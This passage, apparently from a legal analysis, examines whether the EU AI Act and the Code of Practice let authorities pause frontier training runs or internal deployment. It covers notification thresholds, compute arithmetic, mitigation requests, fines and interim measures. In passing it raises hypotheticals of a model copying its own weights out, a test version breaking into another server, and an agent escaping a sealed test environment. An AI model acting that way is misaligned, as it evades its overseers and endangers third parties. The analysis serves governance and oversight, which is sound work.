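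Timing makes it hard to use the test to halt internal use. In the first month there is no successor, and the company may never release one. The Commission would have to show that the agent is essential to a product that does not yet exist, while the company describes its work as an experiment. By month six the company may have announced a launch date, which would make the case easier to prove, but the agent would already have done the work. The alternative condition, an effect on people's rights, does not depend on a future product, so it would be easier to rely on if, for instance, the agent handles personal data.

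### Why training stays outside

Even if every step of the argument succeeds, the Act applies only once staff start to use the system. Pistillo reads Article 2(8) as exempting the period before any deployment, internal or external, which makes his interpretation consistent because the exemption ends when own use begins. Neither he nor Apollo Research argues that internal use brings the earlier training run under the Act, so on this view the run in Texas stays outside it. Whether a developer that intends to release a model already has duties while training it is a separate question.

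The successor's training run also stays outside the Act, at least until the company puts the successor to use. If the Dublin engineers use the coding agent to prepare that run, the Act may cover the agent and the model inside it, but not the run. This reading gives the Commission no authority over the run, whatever orders it can give about the agent. It is less clear whether further training of the agent is exempt. Once engineers in Dublin are using the agent, another round of reinforcement learning on the same model no longer comes "prior to" its being put into service, so Article 2(8) may no longer exempt that work.

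## The Commission's view that duties begin with pre-training

The European Commission considers the training runs of the largest models to be covered by the AI Act, whereas both the restrictive reading and the argument from internal use leave them outside it. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a general-purpose model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and the provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk throughout the lifecycle. In September 2026 the Commission told Soares that these duties apply to a model from the start of that run "until its retirement".

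If the Commission is right, a company training a model in Texas for the European market has obligations under EU law before it has any customers. That would partly address the problem that rules applying only from release come too late, but how much it helps depends on what the obligations are and whether anyone can enforce them before release.

### One model from pre-training to retirement

The idea of a lifecycle comes from the Act's recitals. Under recital 114, providers of models with systemic risk should take "appropriate measures along the entire model's lifecycle", and recital 115 applies the same idea to cybersecurity. The Commission then had to decide when a lifecycle starts, which is difficult because developers rarely build a model in a single step. They distil models (train one on the outputs of another), quantise them (store the weights at lower precision) and merge the weights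 of several into one.

The Commission defines a model broadly. A model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds its general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs before it do not start the lifecycle. If the same company later modifies the model, before or after release, the result still counts as the same model. A base model and the chatbot and coding agent that the company later makes from it are therefore one model at different stages.

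The Commission expects continuous work on systemic risk, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. It also expects providers to keep technical documentation up to date and to apply their copyright policy throughout the model's lifecycle.

### Notifying the Commission

Article 52(1) contains the duty that most clearly concerns training. As given in the European Commission's *Article 52*, which includes the July 2026 amendment, it requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once the condition for systemic risk is met "or it becomes known that it will be met". In practice, the condition is the threshold of 10^25 operations.

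A worked example shows why the last few words matter. For a dense language model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the guidelines approximate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (roughly, the weights) and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text on which the company trains the model. The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text needs

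6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

It passes 10^25 after about 28 percent of the run, or 4.2 trillion tokens. How long that takes depends on the computers used. The table uses the earlier example's assumed rate of 4 × 10^14 useful operations per chip per second.

| | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the run | 10 days | 104 days |
| Model passes 10^25 operations | Day 3 | Day 29 |
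| Two weeks after passing | Day 17 | Day 43 |

The Commission tells providers to estimate a model's total training compute before they start the large run, and to notify if the estimate meets the threshold, because a company knows long before its model passes the threshold that it will. Recital 112 notes that training takes considerable planning, including allocating computing resources in advance. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of reaching the threshold at tens of millions of euros, and few companies spend that much without a plan. If a company could wait until its model had passed the threshold, the deadline on the larger cluster would fall almost a week after the end of the run.

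Providers report the estimate to two significant figures, with their method, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent. In the example, the true figure could be from 2.5 × 10^25 to 4.7 × 10^25, so the duty applies across the whole range. A company that expects to use 9 × 10^24 might actually use 1.2 × 10^25, so it has to monitor its compute use as it goes. The total includes post-training and the compute for generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples. It excludes evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a parent model for distillation.

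Even so, the Commission may not hear about a run before it starts. The two weeks begin when the company knows that its model will meet the threshold. A company that settles its plans six weeks ahead must notify the Commission at least four weeks before the run. If it settles them only the day before, the run on the larger cluster would be over by day 13, yet a notice that day might still be in time unless the Commission can show that the company delayed.

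Notification also does not delay training, because Article 52 contains no waiting period or approval step. A company can start its training run on the day it notifies the Commission, or earlier. The Act does include an approval step for plans to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions, but under Article 52 the Commission can only decide how to classify the model. A provider may argue that its model does not present systemic risks despite the amount of compute used to train it, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. In the Commission's view, the provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, and the provider cannot avoid classification by promising safeguards. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can still designate the model and may fine the company.

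The Commission has been slightly inconsistent about when the other duties start. It told Soares that they apply from the start of pre-training, but according to its FAQ on the guidelines, a provider whose arguments fail is subject to them from the moment the model meets the threshold. In the example, that happens on day 3 on the large cluster, where the difference hardly matters, and on day 29 on the smaller one, where it amounts to a month of training. Perhaps the threshold determines when the extra duties begin, and the lifecycle determines which period the risk assessment has to cover.

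### Risk, security and incidents during training

Article 55 sets the substantive duties for models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The risks to be assessed include those arising from a model's "development", as well as from its release or use, according to the copy of the text in RGPD's *Article 55*. The word "development" is the best support in the articles themselves for the lifecycle view of risk assessment.

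Most of these duties make practical sense during training. Developers regularly save copies of the weights (checkpoints) and can test each one for dangerous capabilities such as hacking. Security arguably matters more before release, because a thief who takes a checkpoint late in the run has most of the finished model.

The Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model as incidents, such as theft of its weights or the model copying its own weights out of the company. According to Soares, the Commission has also said that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident during testing in May 2026.

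Article 55 does not specify how often a company must test a model during training or how much risk is acceptable. Most large developers have agreed to follow the Code of Practice on such questions.

### The Code's commitment to stop

Independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers only models with systemic risk and expressly states that the lifecycle includes development before a model reaches the market.

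Each signatory writes a Framework, a document on how it manages systemic risk. It must finalise the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, and then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. A newcomer with the larger cluster could therefore finish training before it finalises its Framework, though established developers will generally have one already.

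During training, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points that they choose and justify themselves, such as amounts of compute or stages of development. In the example, a company that tested its model after every 5 × 10^24 operations would do so seven times before the run ended. The Code requires a full assessment at least before release, and again when there is reason to think the company's case for the model's safety no longer holds. Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

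Measure 4.2 comes closest to a rule for stopping a training run. Signatories promise to "only proceed with the development" of a model, or with its release or use, if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon will not be, the signatory must reduce them before continuing. Suppose a checkpoint taken 60 percent of the way through the run is much better at planning cyberattacks than the signatory's limits allow. On a plain reading, the signatory must pause the run, add safeguards and assess the model again.

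The specific steps in the Code's measure are keeping the model off the market, restricting its availability, withdrawing it, adding safety or security measures, and repeating the assessment. They don't include suspending a training run, so the duty to pause rests on the general promise. This leaves a company some room to argue that better security during the run had already made the risk acceptable.

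The company decides how much risk is acceptable, and the Code does not set the level at which training has to stop. The Code does require the company to define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on the model's capabilities, including at least one the model has not yet reached. The company must also add a safety margin to allow for problems such as tests that miss some of what the model can do.

The Code is meant to divide responsibility within the company. In the arrangement presumed to be sufficient, a board committee or similar independent body oversees the process. The head of research may be responsible for managing the risk, but an executive with no responsibility for research or products must monitor how that is done. This should make it harder for a research team to approve its own model without proper scrutiny, although everyone with a vote may still work for the company.

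The AI Office has no say in a company's decision to proceed. The Framework must describe "whether" outside actors, including governments, influence that decision, so a company could presumably answer that they don't. The AI Office sees the reasons for a particular decision in the Model Report, which comes long after any decision about whether to continue pre-training. The report is due by the time of release, or in some cases up to 15 business days later.

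The AI Office gets some advance information about unreleased work in other ways. Frameworks contain estimates of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier it has reached so far. A Model Report on a released model describes how the company plans to develop it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, and how more advanced models may differ from current ones. The report also covers any use of the model to develop or evaluate other models. An official who reads these documents carefully could learn that a risky project is coming, but would get only a general picture of it.

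### Who has signed and what it binds

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant here. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. No major Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, is on the Commission's list.

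Signing the Code is voluntary. The Code is a way to show compliance with the law, so its legal force comes from Article 55. The Commission says it will focus its enforcement against signatories on whether they follow the Code, and may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. If a signatory kept training a model after finding the risks unacceptable, the Commission would have a strong argument that the company had also failed to mitigate those risks under Article 55, but it would still have to prove a breach of the Act.

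Companies that have not signed the Code have the same duties under Article 55 and must show compliance by other means, such as by comparing their own measures with the Code. They have not promised to pause. The Commission could argue that a duty to mitigate the risks of development sometimes requires a pause, but that would be harder to prove than a broken commitment.

The Code cannot widen the Act's scope either. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail where the two conflict, so the exclusion of research models in Article 3(63) also applies to the Code. A signatory could accept the whole safety chapter and still argue that the chapter does not yet cover a model it is training.

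### Whether the duties bind before release

The duties fall on providers, and a company that is still training a model has not yet placed it on the market. The duties might already bind the company during training, or they might take effect only at release and then apply retrospectively to how it trained the model.

Article 52 is the best evidence that the duties bind during training. The model in the example passes the threshold months before anyone could buy it. If the duty to notify began only at release, the words "becomes known that it will be met" would have almost no effect, and EU courts generally avoid readings that deprive a provision of its effect. Recital 112 also refers to what providers can know "before the training is completed", which implies that someone can be a provider at that stage. Lexis+, a legal research service, notes in a news item that an earlier Commission question-and-answer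 paper recognised duties, including notification, that relate to the development stage.

The Commission also has an answer to the exclusion in Article 3(63), based on the words "used for". A model during pre-training is arguably not being used for anything, because the company is still developing it. The company usually plans to sell the model, and that commercial aim also fits badly with the word "sole" in recital 97. The argument is clever, but the distinction is perhaps too fine, and it doesn't address the definition of a provider.

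The exemption in Article 2(8) weighs against the Commission's view. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a professional association for privacy and AI governance, relies on it and on Article 3(63) to conclude that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. A company could add that the forward-looking words in Article 52 have a use even if they don't cover unreleased models. For instance, a provider might release a model that took 8 × 10^24 operations to train, keep training it and see that it will soon pass 10^25. "Development" in Article 55 could likewise mean work that continues after release.

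Retrospective duties would be a compromise. On this reading, nothing is enforceable during the training run, but once the company releases the model, it has to answer for the whole lifecycle. The last two sentences of recital 97, as reproduced in *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, fit this reading fairly well. They keep research models outside the definition, "without prejudice to the obligation to comply" when the company later places a model on the market. The reading also fits the summary in *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), which states that duties apply from the start of pre-training "once a model qualifies" as a general-purpose model.

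Some duties, however, can't be performed late. A company can evaluate a model and document its training after the model is finished, but in October it can't give a notice that was due in March or protect weights that were stolen in June. Fining it for these failures would mean punishing it for breaching duties in March and June that applied to it only from October. The Commission could reply that the company always meant to release the model and knew what the law would require. That is a reasonable argument about fairness, but a court might well want a clearer legal basis before upholding a fine.

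The Commission has accepted that providers of models released before August 2025 need not retrain them, or make them unlearn data, where they cannot undo what they did in the past.

For a model that a company intends to release in the EU, the duty to notify probably binds during training, because Article 52 makes little sense otherwise. Whether the Article 55 duties also bind during training is much less certain. In practice, a company that wants to sell its model in Europe will mostly behave as though they do. The question would matter if the Commission objected partway through a training run. On the retrospective reading, the company could argue that it had not yet breached any duty and never would if it abandoned the model.

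The Commission "encourages close informal cooperation" between providers and the AI Office during training, partly so that models can reach the market on time. This rather mild wording may suggest that the Commission is unsure of its authority over training runs.

### Models that never reach the market

The lifecycle view does not by itself cover a model that the company never releases. The Commission consistently connects the duties to a planned release. Its guidelines on the first months of the rules refer to providers training a model "with a view to" placing it on the market, and the Commission's FAQ asks for notification of models "to be placed on the EU market". If a company trains a model purely for its own research in Texas and keeps it there, the model has a lifecycle in the ordinary sense but no provider. The Commission could point to the word "always" in recital 97, but that seems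 too little to replace the missing release. (Internal use in the EU may count as placing a model on the market, in which case the company would be a provider after all.)

The duties may depend on what the company intends, which can change. A company might notify the Commission in January, decide in April that the model is too valuable or too dangerous to sell, and keep it for its own researchers. It is unclear whether its duties would end in April, or whether the Commission could still enforce any it had neglected before then. Another company might say from the start that it has not decided whether to sell its model. The Commission could look at budgets, customer contracts and launch plans, and a developer spending hundreds of millions on a training run would find it hard to claim that it did not intend to sell the model. But a plan to release the model everywhere except in Europe would be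 harder to challenge.

### Unreleased versions of a released model

The Commission's case is much stronger when the unreleased model comes from the same pre-training run as one already on the market. Suppose the company in the example releases a chatbot in June and continues reinforcement learning on another copy of the weights. By October this copy is a far better programmer than the chatbot, and only the company's researchers can use it. Under the guidelines, the copy is a later stage of the same model. The company placed that model on the market in June, so the exclusions for work before release no longer apply, and the duties under Article 55 cover the October version.

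Samwald and colleagues support this reading. Under the Code, a Model Report must describe the versions that a company makes available "and/or" uses, and how their risks differ. The company must also update the report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example through further post-training. An internal version that had become much more dangerous could therefore require a new full assessment, even if the company never released it.

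Pistillo warns against confusing internal deployment with the duties that providers of "covered" models may have before public release, such as those in Article 55. It therefore matters whether an internal version shares its origins with a released model. If the two count as the same model, the Commission can argue that the Act already covers the internal version, without having to show that staff use amounts to placing a model on the market.

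A company could object that the Commission's idea of a single model is artificial. If an outside firm modifies a model using more than a third of the original training compute, the Commission generally treats that firm as the provider of the modified model. In the example, that threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The original developer could use three times that much compute on reinforcement learning and, under the Commission's approach, still have the same model. The Commission treats outsiders differently because the original provider cannot foresee what they will do. That is sensible, but it does not show that the developer's two versions are one product. The Act does not specify how much a model can change before it becomes a different one, and the Commission's guidelines do not bind courts.

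The rule is harder to apply to an early version of a model that the company releases later. If a test version breaks into another company's server in April and the finished model goes on sale in July, the Commission can then argue that the April version was an earlier stage of a marketed model, and that the duty to report incidents covers the model's whole lifecycle. The company can answer that the Code's five-day deadline ran out in April, when the company was not yet a provider. Requiring a report at release, if the duty did not apply before, may be fairer, but the authorities would then learn of the dangerous test three months after it happened, too late to act on it.

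This argument does not extend to a model with a new pre-training run, because that run starts a new lifecycle. If the company trains a successor from scratch, the June release does not make it the provider of the successor, even if the June model wrote most of the training code. The position is less clear for distillation. The guidelines mention it as one reason a model's boundaries are hard to define, but do not say whether releasing a small distilled model also places its much larger, unreleased parent on the market. A distilled model with its own large pre-training run seems to be a separate model under the Commission's rule, and in that case a company could sell it in Europe without placing the parent on the market.

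## What EU authorities can order before release

Even if the AI Act applies to an unreleased model, the Commission can stop work on it only if it has a legal power to do so. Its powers over general-purpose models are to request information, evaluate a model and request measures (Articles 91 to 93), and to impose fines (Article 101). None of these articles mentions training, so a power to halt a training run would have to come from their more general wording. The Act's separate powers over AI systems matter more for internal use, and data protection authorities have their own powers.

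### Information and access

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support the AI Office, can also prompt a request.

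During a training run, officials could ask for the latest compute estimate, test results from checkpoints or a list of people with access to the weights. The company would have to answer, but it could keep training. It might also refuse by arguing that it is not yet the provider of the unreleased model. If it already sells another model, the Commission has a reasonable counterargument, because it can ask for whatever it needs to assess the provider's compliance "with this Regulation", which is broader than compliance for one model.

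Under Article 92, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of a model after consulting the AI Board. It can do so if the provider's information is not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint outside experts for this work and request access to the model through APIs or other technical means, including source code.

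The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the access that the Commission can require. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access can include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of what Commission officials do.

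PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reports that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, called employee-level access "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard" when the draft came out in March. The association also objected that a company could not contest the terms of access before complying. The Commission kept employee-level access in the final version.

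An official given the permissions that let some of a developer's employees cancel a training job could presumably cancel one too, but doing so would exceed the decision that granted the access. The access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, which are to assess compliance and investigate risk.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 does not require officials to wait for release, so Stan is correct if the Commission's view of the model's lifecycle is right. Otherwise, a company can argue that there is not yet a general-purpose AI model to evaluate or a provider to question.

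### The three measures in Article 93

The power that comes closest to an order to stop is in Article 93. As the European Commission's *Article 93* gives it, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request providers to:

- "take appropriate measures to comply" with Articles 53 and 54;
- "implement mitigation measures", if an evaluation under Article 92 has led to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
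- "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

The verb "request" is misleadingly polite, since a provider that fails to comply risks a fine.

The compliance measures are narrow because they cover only Articles 53 and 54. Article 53 deals mainly with documentation, copyright and a public summary of the training data, and Article 54 requires providers outside the Union to appoint a representative in it. This part of Article 93 leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties to assess systemic risk and secure the weights. A request based on Article 53 might make a company stop training on works whose owners have opted out, but the company could drop those works and continue the run. If a dangerous model is poorly secured, the Commission can fine the provider for breaching Article 55, but it has to carry out an evaluation before it can request mitigation.

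The market measures need no prior evaluation. They are the most drastic of the three for a company with customers, but they do very little to an unreleased model. In the amended text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means returning a system to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use, but only if it has been "made available to deployers". The Act defines both terms for systems but not for models. If the same meaning carries over to models, there would be nothing to recall before release, because the developer still has the model.

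The Commission could still use a market measure in advance by forbidding a company to release the model it is training. This would remove much of the commercial reason for the training run, but the company could finish the model and use it for research in Texas.

The Commission also could not properly ban a company's existing chatbot to make the company stop training a successor. The measure applies to "the model", and restricting one model to control another would invite a challenge for misuse of powers. The position is different if both versions come from the same pre-training run, because the Commission regards them as one model.

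### Whether mitigation can mean a pause

The remaining possible basis for a pause is the Commission's power to request mitigation measures. The Act does not define that term, and suspending a risky activity is an obvious way to reduce its risk. Article 93 somewhat supports this reading because it lists restriction, withdrawal and recall separately, so mitigation must include measures other than taking a model off the market. Article 55 also requires providers to deal with risks from a model's development, and it would be odd if the Commission could never request mitigation at the stage where those risks arise. Signatories of the Code of Practice have already promised to continue development only if they find the risks acceptable, so a request to pause could add little to that commitment.

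The arguments against this reading are also strong. The legislators listed the most drastic measures separately and limited them to the market. A company would argue that they cannot have meant the general word "mitigation" to include an even more drastic measure, a ban on developing the model at all. When they meant "suspend" elsewhere in the Act, they wrote it, as in the rules on real-world testing. Article 2(8) also still exempts development before release, at least on the restrictive reading.

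The definition of systemic risk causes another difficulty. It covers risks that have a significant impact on the Union market and can spread at scale "across the value chain", meaning the businesses and users that build on a model. A company could argue that a model used only by its own researchers has no value chain. The Commission could reply that the harm would still spread if the weights were stolen or an agent got into other companies' systems. The Commission's reply is reasonable, but it relies on a fairly loose reading of the definition.

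Much would depend on how the Commission worded its request. Suppose an evaluation of a checkpoint finds that the model can plan serious cyberattacks and that a large number of employees can copy its weights. The Commission could ask the company to do one of the following:

- restrict access to the weights within a week;
- do no further training until it has restricted access;
- abandon the model.

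Restricting access is plainly mitigation. Halting a training run until the company fixes a specific problem is arguably mitigation too, since the pause is meant to get a safeguard in place and ends once the company adds it. An order to abandon the model seems to go beyond what "mitigation" means. For internal deployment, the Commission could ask a company to cut an agent off from the internet, or to stop staff from using it until monitoring works. A permanent ban on internal use would be much harder to defend.

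Proportionality, a general principle of EU law, supports the same conclusion. The Commission would have to show that a measure is suitable, that nothing milder would work and that the burden is not excessive. A pause is in one respect easier to justify because developers save checkpoints and can usually resume from the last one. Leaving 100,000 chips idle would cost $4.8 million a day at an assumed $2 per chip per hour, but the company could use them for other work. A pause would also set the company back against its competitors, and it would be entitled to ask why better security alone would not be enough.

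On balance, a short, conditional pause is defensible as a mitigation measure if the Act already applies to the model, though a company would have plenty of arguments for contesting that reading.

A provider could also agree to a pause. Article 93 allows for a "structured dialogue" before the Commission requests any measure, and if the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision. Such a commitment is probably the most realistic way for the Commission to obtain a binding halt, since a provider that had offered to suspend a run would find it awkward to argue later that suspension is not mitigation. The sanction for breaking a commitment is not entirely clear, because Article 101 does not list it as a separate ground for a fine, but the Commission can reopen closed proceedings if a provider does not respect its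 commitments.

### Fines and the time it takes to act

According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider intentionally or negligently breaches the relevant provisions, fails to answer an information request properly, refuses access for an evaluation or does not comply with a measure under Article 93. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

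The threat of a fine is serious for a large company, but a new laboratory with little or no revenue faces at most €15 million. That is 3 percent of the cost of a €500 million training run. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which accumulate for each day of disobedience, where it explains how to set the amount of a penalty, but it doesn't give the Commission the power to impose them on model providers. A company that keeps training after a request to stop therefore risks a capped fine, but no daily penalties while it continues.

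Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The March draft set the minimum at 14 days. The training run may be long over by the time the Commission imposes a fine. PPC Land reports that the draft gave the Commission five years to do so.

Providers also have procedural rights when they face a request under Article 93. Article 94 of the AI Act gives model providers the rights in Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. These include at least 10 working days to comment before an authority takes a measure, unless the matter is too urgent. A request for mitigation also needs an evaluation first. The timetable below is a hypothetical, fairly fast one for a run where the company gives notice of the start on the first day.

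| Step | Assumed length | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| Information request and reply | 10 days | Day 10 |
| Consulting the AI Board and deciding on access | 10 days | Day 20 |
| Evaluation of a checkpoint | 30 days | Day 50 |
| Hearing the company | 14 days | Day 64 |

In the earlier example, the run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations took 10 days on 100,000 chips and 104 days on 10,000. The 10-day run would be ending at about the time the company answered the first letter. In the 104-day run, the request would arrive on day 64, with 40 days of training left and about 2.2 × 10^25 operations done. Authorities could affect internal deployment much more easily. If staff use the finished model for six months, a request on day 64 would still leave about four months of use.

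The Commission can speed this up by preparing before the run starts, since it may know from the company's notification or earlier reports that a large model is coming. But it cannot evaluate a model that does not exist yet, and an evaluation of the previous model may not give rise to serious concern about the new one.

### Interim measures

The Commission can act faster under Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation than under Article 93. It can order interim measures against a model provider before opening proceedings for a fine. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, and there must be a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that on a first look the provider seems to have broken the Act.

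Under the regulation, such measures can include keeping a model off the market. The word "including" suggests that other measures are possible, and an official acting urgently might well read it as covering a temporary stop to training. The Commission would not need to complete an evaluation first. It might easily find an apparent infringement if a company had plainly failed to notify a training run above 10^25 operations, or had left its model's weights unprotected.

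This power has a questionable legal basis because it appears in an implementing regulation, which the Commission adopted by itself under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act. Article 92(6) covers the arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6) covers arrangements and "procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine. Neither article mentions interim measures, and an implementing act may fill in details but cannot add to the essential content of the law it implements. By contrast, the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, itself gives the Commission the power to order interim measures.

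A company could therefore challenge even an interim ban on release, though the Commission could defend it as an urgent version of the market restriction in Article 93. Article 93 has no matching power to restrict training, unless a court first accepts that mitigation can include a pause. The powers are too new to have any case law.

### A data centre in Texas

A request under Article 93 goes to the company, so the location of its chips does not make it invalid. A company in California can comply by telling its engineers in Texas to pause the job. If the company refuses, the Commission cannot stop the job. Commission officials cannot enter an American data centre or switch off the computers without US consent, and an American court is unlikely to enforce the request.

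The Commission could collect a fine from the company's assets in Europe, since its fines are enforceable through the member states' courts. That would hurt a company with a large European business, but a company with no European assets could ignore the fine unless it hoped to sell in Europe later.

The request is also harder to justify when the training run is abroad. In a 2017 competition case about the chip maker Intel, the Court of Justice accepted that EU law can apply to conduct abroad if its effects in the Union are foreseeable, immediate and substantial. A chatbot available in Paris easily meets such a test, but a half-trained model in Texas affects Europe only if the company releases it, somebody steals it or it does damage during a test. If the company plans to sell the model in Europe, that plan is probably enough of a link. If it plans to keep the model in the United States, the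 Commission would have to rely on the chance of an accident or theft, and the company would have a good argument that these are matters for the American authorities.

### Orders against AI systems

Authorities have considerably stronger powers over AI systems. Through market surveillance, they can inspect a product, order its maker to correct it, and ban it if the maker does not. National authorities do most of this work under the AI Act. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, gives the AI Office exclusive competence over systems based on a general-purpose model if the same provider developed both the model and the system.

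The Act had already given the AI Office surveillance powers over such systems. The amendment makes the AI Office's competence exclusive and extends it to systems built on a model from another company in the same group. It also covers deployers that belong to the provider's group. If a California company built a coding agent on its own model and its Irish subsidiary used the agent, the AI Office would be responsible. There are exceptions for systems related to certain regulated products, for critical infrastructure, for the administration of justice, and for some systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. None of these would normally apply to a coding agent.

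The AI Office can order access to a system and make a company keep its data. Its officials can also enter business premises, but only in the Union. There they can copy records, question staff and call on the national police if the company obstructs them. They can seal premises "for the duration of, and to the extent necessary for, the inspection". Sealing a European developer's data centre could interrupt a training run for a day or two, but only as a side effect of securing evidence.

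The AI Office also receives the powers in Article 16(3) of the market surveillance regulation, which include requiring corrective actions as severe as destroying a product or otherwise making it inoperable. Another clause of the Omnibus requires the AI Office to notify national authorities before it prohibits or restricts a system from being made available "or put into service" on their markets. Since putting into service includes a provider's own use in the Union, this clause implies that the AI Office can in some cases prevent or restrict internal deployment of a system. No clause about models implies a similar power.

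If the company does not obey, the AI Office can impose periodic penalties as well as fines. The limit is clumsily worded but seems to be 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day, or about €2.7 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion. A company also faces a fine for breaking binding commitments about a system, but Article 101 does not clearly provide for such a fine when the commitments are about a model.

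The AI Office can order a company to take the measures necessary to comply with the Act, but very few of the Act's rules apply to an internal coding agent. Such an agent is unlikely to be a high-risk system, and the main high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The Act bans certain practices, such as manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, and it requires companies to support AI literacy among their staff. A developer could follow all these rules and still run an internal agent that is very good at breaking into computers.

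Danger alone may not give the AI Office grounds for an order. Article 16 of the market surveillance regulation allows action against a product that is liable to compromise its users' health or safety, even if it otherwise complies. But the Omnibus refers only to the paragraph that lists corrective actions, not the one with that condition, and its own procedure for orders concerns compliance. The "users" here would also be engineers in Dublin, not the people most at risk from an agent that attacks a hospital's network.

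The Act therefore imposes relevant duties for models without a clear power to halt them, and gives authorities a fairly clear power to halt systems, to which few relevant duties apply. The Commission could argue that a breach of Article 55 by the model's provider is a reason to disable the system that contains the model. That argument seems weak, because the Act covers the supervision of models and systems in separate sections, with different conditions for each. Even a successful order would stop only one tool in Europe. The company would keep the weights, and its engineers in California could keep using the agent.

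None of this applies to training, because Article 2(8) exempts the development of systems, as well as models, until the company puts the system on the market or into service.

### Real-world tests and sandboxes

The Act's express powers to stop work before release cover certain supervised tests. Under Article 60, a provider may test a high-risk system in real-world conditions before marketing it, for example by trying a recruitment tool on real applicants. The provider needs an approved plan and a legal presence or representative in the Union, generally needs the informed consent of the people involved, and must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

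If a serious incident happens during the test, the provider must take immediate steps to reduce the risk. Otherwise it must suspend the test until it has done so, or end it. Under the Future of Life Institute's version of *Article 76*, a national authority that learns of a serious incident, or has other grounds to think that the conditions for testing are not met, may suspend or terminate the test "on its territory" or require changes to it.

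Authorities can use this power to halt an activity before release, and can support it with unannounced inspections. It is unlikely to cover a frontier training run, because training a model on text in a data centre is not a test of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. A general-purpose model is also not a high-risk system merely because it is powerful, and a German authority's order would have no effect on a test in Texas.

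An internal agent that researchers try out on the live internet is a closer case. Article 2(8) does not exempt real-world testing, and it makes no distinction there between high-risk and other systems. Such a test might therefore fall within the Act even though nobody has released the agent. But Article 60 sets conditions only for high-risk systems, and the power to suspend in Article 76 depends on those conditions. A test of an ordinary coding agent could lose its exemption without coming under any authority's power to stop it. (If an agent escapes from a test environment that was meant to be sealed, the company will also say that it never intended a real-world test at all.)

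The other case is the AI regulatory sandbox, in which a company develops or tests a system under an authority's supervision, according to an agreed plan, and gets guidance on the law in return. Under Article 57(11), an authority that finds a significant risk with no effective mitigation can suspend the testing or the company's participation, temporarily or permanently. The Omnibus, as the European Parliament and Council adopted it, did not change that paragraph, but it gave member states until August 2027 to have at least one sandbox running and allowed the AI Office to set up a sandbox for systems based on their provider's own model.

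An AI Office sandbox could in theory host the kind of system that frontier developers build, and the amended Act expressly mentions training among the activities a sandbox can support. The AI Office would have the same power to suspend as national authorities. But joining is voluntary, and smaller companies get priority. Removing a company from a sandbox also does not necessarily stop its work. Unless some other rule applies, it can keep developing the system under the general exemption in Article 2(8). The AI Office would then know less about that work than it did while the company was in the sandbox.

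### Data protection orders

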